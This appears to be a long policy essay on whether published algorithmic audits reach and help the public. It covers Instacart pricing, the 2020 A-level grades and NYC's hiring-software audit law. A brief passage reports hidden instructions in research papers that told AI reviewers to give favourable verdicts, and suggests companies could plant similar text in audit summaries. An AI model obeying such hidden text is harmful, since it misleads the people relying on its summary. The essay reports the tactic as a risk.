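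The findings came out on 9 December 2025. A senator announced a bill the same day, and at least 12 members of Congress wrote letters within two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 16 December, Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate, and included a petition with 41,990 signatures. A day later, Reuters reported that the FTC was already investigating. Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool*. The company ended the price tests on 22 December.

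Instacart credited customer feedback for its decision to end the price tests. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests* pointed out that the decision followed a demand from Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. Consumer Reports credited its own investigation. So much happened within 13 days that nobody can separate these causes, but all of them depended on the test that revealed the price differences, because shoppers could not have complained about differences they had no way of seeing.

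The reversal was also narrower than it sounded. Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts and promotions on different customers.

#### What happened in 2026

Consumer Reports writes that Maryland's governor championed a ban on personalised grocery prices after the investigation and signed it on 28 April. The ban took effect on 1 October. According to *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026), it stops food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set higher prices. Consumer advocates complained that its exemptions would weaken it. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country.

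Instacart supported the Maryland law. In *Why Instacart Supports Maryland's New Pricing Law*, Aden-Wansbury says on the company's behalf that it had never used personal data in the way the law prohibits. If that is true, the law would not have prevented the tests that inspired it. An intermediary can draw attention to one practice and lead lawmakers to ban a related one instead.

The factual question was still open in October 2026, when the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain within 45 days what data they use to set prices (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). A regulator can demand information that the 437 shoppers could only infer.

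### A-level results day

The pupils who protested against their algorithmic grades in August 2020 had been due to take A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to assign grades by rank, with a spread based largely on the school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had an A* could therefore be denied one. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

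Nearly 40% of the grades pupils received on 13 August were lower than their teachers' estimates. Four days later, the government replaced those grades with the teachers' estimates.

Each pupil could compare the official grade with a teacher's estimate, so nobody had to build a test set or recruit volunteers. The housing tenant has no similar comparison, because nobody has told her where a fair system would have placed her. Reporters used Ofqual's figures to show that, nationally, top grades had risen by more than twice as much at private schools as at comprehensives. Ofqual's 319-page technical report, published the same day, was useful mainly to statisticians.

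The pupils could still see only part of what was happening. Those whose grades the algorithm had raised had no reason to protest. The teachers' estimates were generous, and after the reversal about 38% of grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. People who applied to university in later years, who were not among the protesters, had to compete with those grades.

### Where the data came from

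| | Gender Shades | Instacart | A-levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the data | Two researchers, who made it | 437 volunteers, who made it | Every pupil, from a results slip |
| Skill and labour | A new photo collection, a dermatologist and statistical analysis | Hour-long sessions, then checking thousands of prices | Almost none to see the harm; reporters and statisticians to explain it |
| Who applied pressure | The press, competitors and later campaigners | Congress, regulators, investors and customers | Pupils, parents and the press |
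| What changed | Smaller error gaps within seven months | Item price tests ended in 13 days | Teachers' grades restored in four days |
| What did not | Other face-analysis tasks | Tests of discounts | Inflated grades for one year group |

In two of these successes, outsiders generated the data themselves, and in the third the authorities had to send people their results. None began with somebody reading a voluntary disclosure. Ofqual's report was the closest to an ordinary disclosure, and its role was secondary. The 2050 Calculator, by contrast, was entirely open, and hardly anyone disputed it.

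Three famous cases can't show how often audits succeed. Researchers write follow-ups about audits that got a reaction, and audits that were ignored are harder to find.

The cases suggest that published disclosure is indispensable when outsiders cannot test a system themselves. Anyone can open an Instacart account or send photos to a face-analysis product. Submitting 437 invented applications for public housing would be unlawful and would make real applicants wait longer. For housing, welfare and policing, outsiders depend on the agency for data on applications and approvals in each group. For a product that anyone can use, a right to test it may be more useful than another report about it.

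A notice can at least show investigators where to look. Groundwork doubts that New York's notice about algorithmic prices will help shoppers much, but thinks it might point researchers and enforcers to companies that deserve more scrutiny.

### Changing before anyone reads

Disclosers may also improve without any help from readers. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman call this the "telltale heart" effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he is convinced that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. A company that has to publish an unflattering number may likewise overestimate how many people will notice it, and so fix the problem. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier research that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information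 but a significant effect on those who produce it, though not always for the better.

The telltale heart effect is attractive to designers because it would make low readership almost irrelevant. It is hard to test, because a discloser that changes its behaviour after publishing may be responding to actual readers or only to the thought of them. The timing of the change helps to distinguish the two. The chemical companies that cut their toxic emissions before the public or the press reacted fit the effect well. British pay reporting is a less clear case, because newspapers were naming the worst firms, so employers had a real audience.

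Gender Shades contains a little evidence of both. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results and two weeks after the first press coverage. It can hardly have done all the work in those two weeks, so it probably started because it expected the coverage. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days, including months of bad publicity. Amazon and Kairos could read about the audit and might have guessed that they would be next, yet both had large gaps that August. Companies seem to respond less to a general possibility of scrutiny than to a letter with their results and a publication date.

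A regulator could test this by telling a random half of the agencies in a register that a university team will read their entries in March, and telling the rest nothing. If the notified agencies improve their group figures or descriptions more than the others do before March, the expectation of being read is causing the improvement. The regulator could later show every agency its visitor numbers and see whether the improvement lasts. The effect depends on agencies overestimating their audience, which for the Dutch register was about 400 visitors a week. Any agency can count the visitors to a web page, so I expect some of the improvement to fade.

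### AI assistants as readers

Until recently, a tenant without a journalist's help had to read the register herself. Now she can give the entry to an AI assistant and ask what it means. The assistant can read a 90,000-word system card, including a long appendix, in minutes, so anyone who thinks to ask can now find a figure buried on page 83.

The most direct evidence comes from research on privacy policies. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (Bolun Sun, Yifan Zhou and Haiyun Jiang, 2025) tested an assistant that guided people through a website's policy without waiting for their questions. Among 100 participants, those who used it scored an average of 2.6 out of 3 for comprehension, compared with 1.8 for the others, and took 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8. The public is short of both understanding and time, and the gains in each were large, though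 the comprehension test was very brief.

People do much worse when they have to work out what to ask. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models on their own identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than the control group. Users left out details the model needed and didn't always accept its correct suggestions. Current models are far stronger than the 2024 models tested, but a better model can't by itself make the tenant mention that she was moved away from her doctor.

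These experiments were about medicine, not housing, and none used a fairness audit, but the analogy seems reasonable. "Is this system biased?" is a poor question, as the worked example with 50 and 32 selections showed, and a lay reader doesn't know that. If an assistant replies with a definite yes or no, its answer relies on a measure of fairness that she didn't choose and wasn't told about.

#### Overconfident summaries

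A reader who relies on a summary could come away too sure of a finding. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Many of the models dropped the limits on a finding, so that a result about the people in one study became a statement about people in general. A summary of an audit could go wrong in the same way, turning "no large gap between men and women among last year's applicants" into "the tool is fair".

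*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A tenant who gets four fluent paragraphs about her impact ratio is unlikely to check the table.

Organisations may also learn to write their disclosures for AI readers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers containing instructions, invisible to human readers, that told AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. A company could hide a similar instruction in its audit summary. Developers have been making their assistants more resistant to hidden instructions, but a regulator could simply forbid disclosers from using them.

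#### What an assistant cannot supply

AI assistants reduce the time and expertise a reader needs, somewhat for lay readers and perhaps more for professionals. A reporter could use one to check all 1,450 descriptions in the Dutch register and list those that omit results by group, a task no newspaper would have paid someone to do by hand.

Assistants do much less about access and action. If the agency never collected applicants' ethnicity, the assistant can't compare results by ethnicity. If the tenant has no other housing authority to apply to, a perfect explanation may help her write a better complaint but won't otherwise change her situation. The assistant also works for one person at a time. It can tell her that her result looks odd, but it doesn't put her in touch with the 200 other people who asked the same thing that week, which a tenants' association does without any technology.

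The discloser could find out whether an assistant helps by repeating its comprehension test with half the readers using one. The test should include a version of the entry with the group counts removed, for which the right answer is "you can't tell from this", because an assistant that guesses in that case is worse than no assistant.

### Who pays and what they look at

People who read on the public's behalf need money, and their funders have their own interests. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped to pay for the Instacart test, and four other funders support Consumer Reports' wider work on technology and prices. Groundwork campaigns for economic policies and openly describes its work as advancing new narratives. These interests may explain why the $1,200 figure got more prominence than the failure to find any demographic pattern, though they don't make the prices in the screenshots wrong.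 Funding also affects which systems get tested. A foundation can reach millions of shoppers by paying for one investigation of Instacart, so it would be much harder to persuade one to fund a test of a housing program with 3,000 applicants.

Problems that have already received attention tend to receive more. *Saving Face* reports that by October 2019 Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the accuracy gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had shamed them. In guessing age, which nobody had audited, both companies' accuracy was still 29 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for the group with the best results. Raji and colleagues think audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors publish. A US government laboratory later tested 189 algorithms on the task that matters most to a police suspect, deciding whether two photos show the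 same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Researchers also tend to study some languages and groups more than others. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of audits of online platforms, found them heavily concentrated on English. Of the 46 studies that looked at group characteristics, 38 covered gender, and 32 of those treated it as having two categories. None covered age on its own. If the tenant's problem is that the system mishandles applications in Bengali, or from people over 80, researchers may take a long time to notice.

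Auditors who create fake accounts or collect data automatically also take a legal risk, because they may break a website's terms of service and, in the United States, face a claim under computer crime law. Gender Shades avoided most of this risk by using products as their makers intended. Companies can also cut off researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Confidentiality agreements can also keep experts away. Before the A-level results, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, who declined to take part because the agreement they would have had to sign could have stopped them from commenting afterwards. With their help, Ofqual might have learned of the problems in April, rather than from the public in August.

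### Regulators and the people affected

Bran Knowles and John Richards draw a more radical conclusion from the public's inability to read documentation. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), they argue that people don't form their trust in AI by examining individual systems, and couldn't, but instead rely on institutions that set rules and visibly enforce them. Passengers board a plane without asking for its maintenance log because they assume somebody with the power to ground it has read it. On this view, documentation is still essential, but its proper reader is an outside auditor, and giving someone the authority to act on it matters more than publishing it for everyone.

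This matches what the BritainThinks participants said they wanted, which was for everything to be public and for somebody else to check it. Unlike volunteers, a regulator can compel nine companies to answer within 45 days, has a budget that doesn't depend on news coverage, and can examine dull systems as well as famous ones.

A regulator can be wrong or have a stake in the outcome. Ofqual, for example, designed the algorithm it was responsible for regulating. Experts also tend to measure what they have already thought of. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because a face-checking system locked them out of their accounts. An audit with only two gender categories couldn't show this problem, but the drivers knew about it because it happened to them.

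The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2020, when Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews seemed to cut out Black people and keep white ones. They posted test pictures, others copied them, and within days thousands of people were running a crude experiment together. Twitter's researchers had tested the system before launch and missed the problem. Their later analysis found a small bias in the same direction, about four percentage points from equal treatment, which the users had overstated. The company stopped cropping most photos automatically.

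That division of labour seems better than choosing between experts and the public. *WeAudit* (2025) tries to build it into software that helps ordinary users audit generative AI alongside its developers. An agency could do this more simply by giving the tenants' association a small yearly grant to log complaints about the ranking program, and giving an independent statistician the full data under an agreement that allows publication. If the log showed, say, ten complaints from people whom the program had placed far from their doctors, the statistician would check whether those cases were typical, and the agency would have to publish a reply within a month.

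## Judging a whole disclosure: New York City's audits of hiring software

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, four years after it dropped the bill to publish agencies' source code. The law requires private employers to publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants. It can help job seekers directly only if all four assumptions about the public hold.

### What the law requires

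An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces this rule, explains the audit in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of selection rates.

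The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one from there. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose group is unknown and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on the website is enough.

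The law covers jobs based at least partly in a New York office, and remote jobs attached to one. It doesn't cover software that searches for people who haven't applied. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So if two employers use the same software, only one of them may need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score.

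This law doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a large gap, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Applicants also have few options. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" of the tool, but the city's guide mentions only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) confirms that employers need not offer a human-only review unless another law requires one. According to the paper, the law relies on informed job seekers to avoid biased tools. Their choices and the risk of a federal discrimination case are supposed to push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools.

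### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law in its first months. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students checked the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

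The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they might have missed. They found 18 employers that had published an audit (5%) and 13 that had posted a notice (3%), including 11 that had done both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The 5% may be too high. The researchers drew their 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly employers of recent Cornell graduates and large providers of internships. But they had added some employers to the list because an earlier search had found their audits.

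Students who failed to find an audit within the half hour had often clicked through almost 20 pages. Of the documents students thought might be hiring-software audits, only 31% were. The rest included privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits.

#### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the audit on a page that nobody found. Or it might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding an audit. In every case, an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

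Their emails to employers produced 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply to it. Some of these employers may have been wrong, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the decision.

Some employers appear to hide bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Before the students began, one employer had taken down an audit with impact ratios below 0.8, the American benchmark. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that remained public, only nine were below 0.8.

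For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering a later and larger collection, made up of every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier count but doesn't contradict it, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, but nobody knows how much of that software the law covers.

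### Reading JetBlue's audit

Suppose an applicant to the airline JetBlue does find its posted audit of a tool from the hiring-software company HireVue. If it is like most of these audits, she will see the names of the auditor, employer and vendor, followed by tables with very little explanation. The invented figures below show the kind of information the law requires.

| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
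|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 52 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.92 |
| Sex unknown | 60 | Not included | Not included | Not included |

She can learn from a table like this that an outside firm compared men and women, and that women scored above the median slightly less often. But she can't be sure that the applicants in the table applied to JetBlue. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in HireVue audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. They think the four companies' reports probably include results from the same analyses, though they could not confirm it. The table may therefore mostly describe people who applied to other companies, such as a bank or a clothing shop.

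She also can't tell how the groups compare at the cutoff score for interviews. If the employer in the invented example interviews only the top 20 of the 200 people whose sex is known, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio among those interviewed is 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. The summary would still show 0.92.

The 60 people of unknown sex could also change the result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If all 60 were women and none scored above the median, the women's rate would be 48 ÷ 160, or 30%, and their ratio 0.58. If all 60 were women and all scored above it, the ratio would be 1.30. These cases are extreme. On the same assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that reported how many people had missing data. That figure fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that people with missing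 data were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

The law requires figures only for sex and race, so an applicant who is 60 or has a disability learns nothing about how the tool treats people like her. She also cannot compare the tool with human recruiters, who might be more biased.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores will usually find little bias, even if the tool is biased against real applicants.

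### Following 1,000 applicants

In the table below, 1,000 people each apply to a different employer like those in the Cornell study. No one has measured how many applicants find, read, understand or act on these audits, so four of the five rates come from other studies or are assumed.

| Step | Rate | Source of the rate | Applicants left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer has published an audit | 5.2% | Measured here: 14 of 267 employers with New York jobs | 52 |
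| The applicant finds it | 20% | Assumed | 10 |
| She opens it to read it | 26% | Borrowed: students who opened NameDrop's privacy policy | 2.7 |
| She understands which group does worse | 60% | Borrowed: FairAware users who named the right group | 1.6 |
| She acts, for example by not applying or by complaining | 10% | Assumed | 0.16 |

On these figures, about one applicant in 6,000 acts on an audit. The borrowed rates are probably too high, because some people open a document without reading it, and FairAware highlighted the worst results in colour. The 10% rate for acting is higher than the five to seven percentage points by which test scores changed school choices in Charlotte, because the Charlotte figures included families who ignored the scores.

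The next table shows how the result changes with the assumed rates and with the rate of publication.

| What changes | Applicants who act, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 |
| 5% find the audit, or 80% | 0.04, or 0.65 |
| 2% of those who understand it act, or 30% | 0.03, or 0.49 |
| 80% find it and 30% act | 2.0 |
| 50% of employers publish | 1.6 |
| 50% publish, 80% find it and 30% act | 19 |

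Publication limits the result most. Even if every later step worked perfectly, at most 52 of the 1,000 people could act, because the other 948 have nothing to find. Doubling any one rate doubles the result, but the publication rate has the most room to grow. Nobody knows whether it could reach 50%, because that depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which is also unknown.

The result also depends on the borrowed rates. The study of software shoppers measured finding and opening a licence as a single step, and about 0.1% of shoppers did it. Using that figure for the two steps combined would cut the result to roughly one applicant in 320,000.

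Even an employer with a published audit would hardly notice applicants acting on it. Out of 10,000 applicants a year, about 31 would act, and most of those would probably apply elsewhere without saying why. Many others would need work too badly to turn down a possible job.

The calculation leaves out employers' reactions, which may matter more. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company that replied to Wright and colleagues had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. Dropping the software helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it discriminate less.

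### Two complaints in two years

An applicant who suspects a violation can complain to the department online or through 311, the city's helpline. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years.

The complaints process may explain part of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff had made 12 test calls to 311 about hiring tools, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out the HireVue audits with matching results, so they have a commercial interest in the law.

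When a caller does get through, the department asks for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer illegally failed to tell her about the tool is unlikely to know either.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Although these violations were not proven, the large difference suggests that the department's review was superficial.

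The department found the 32 companies through lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review would therefore have missed any employer that had hidden its audit or never commissioned one.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, train its staff and check that employers repeat their audits every year. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. But it had received hardly any complaints and had reviewed only employers that had published audit results, so it had few ways to find such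 evidence.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to search for violations on its own, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it can. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which makes the auditors' view more plausible, although the law firm was describing the department's powers in general.

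The department has become more active in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools before the department asks for one. But much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

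### Repairing the weak steps

#### Reasons for exemption

Because publication limits the result most, the most useful change would be to have employers explain why an audit is missing. The city could require this of any employer that scores or ranks applicants by software but considers itself exempt. Such an employer might write, "We use software to rank applicants. Recruiters read every application and give the ranking no more weight than experience, so Local Law 144 does not apply." A former recruiter who knows that nobody reads past the first 50 names could then report the employer. Some employers already post a statement that they don't use covered tools.

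Wright and colleagues would go further and cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking of job seekers, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would end most arguments about exemption, but many more employers would need an audit. Business groups object to definitions this broad. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told the Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several newer AI bills could cover routine business software and impose heavy costs. This objection is somewhat persuasive against requiring audits for everyone, but much less so against requiring the publication of two sentences.

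#### Active inspection

Employers could still give false reasons, so somebody has to check them. The department could choose 100 employers at random each year, ask what software they use and watch a demonstration of it. If 30 of them were using a covered tool without an audit, the true share would probably be between about 22% and 40%. This would be the first real estimate of non-compliance, and it would not depend on complaints.

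Tomkowitz also argued that the city should set clear standards before it enforces them. Under Local Law 144, the department has set no requirements for test data, so an inspector who found an audit based on random numbers might struggle to say which rule it broke. Minimum standards for data would help honest employers as well as applicants.

#### The risk of publishing

Employers have a stronger reason to object to publication itself. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* warns that published results could expose employers to discrimination lawsuits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. A federal lawsuit could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to hide a bad audit and risk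 the fine.

That advice dates from 2024, and the federal risk has since changed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the rules against practices that unintentionally exclude a group. Employers who publish a low ratio may now have less to fear from federal officials, but they also have less reason to improve it.

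The city could ask the state or federal government to protect employers from lawsuits based on their published audits. More employers would then publish, but people rejected by a biased tool could lose their best evidence. Inspections seem a better answer, because they make hiding an audit riskier without taking anything away from applicants.

Lawmakers could also set a minimum impact ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest, or prohibit discriminatory results directly. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and also requires notice. Either rule would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them, so it would work properly only with inspections.

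#### A central repository

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the city, which would publish them in one place in a machine-readable format. They also want old audits to stay online, because some employers had posted new ones at the same web address and erased the previous year's results.

If a repository raised the share of applicants who find an audit from 20% to 40%, the number who act would rise only from 0.16 to 0.33 per 1,000. Researchers and inspectors would gain more, since they could compare hundreds of audits without spending hundreds of hours looking for them. Job sites could also use the data to show an employer's figures next to the "apply" button.

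The city could go further by barring employers from using a covered tool until its audit is in the repository. Employers would probably complain about delays, and they often depend on vendors for the data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, but employers could refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor agreed to supply what the auditor needs.

#### Better summaries and something to do

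A more useful summary would state how much of the data came from the employer's own applicants, use the score that decides who advances, and show how far missing data could change each ratio. Auditors could do this with existing methods if employers and vendors gave them the data.

Applicants also need a way to respond to an audit without giving up on the job. Wright and colleagues recommend letting every job seeker opt out of the tool, with clear rules for how employers present the choice. Employers would have to pay people to read those applications, which gives them a reason to make the option hard to find. An applicant deciding whether to opt out would need to know how human reviewers treat her group, so the researchers want employers to publish figures on human reviewers too.
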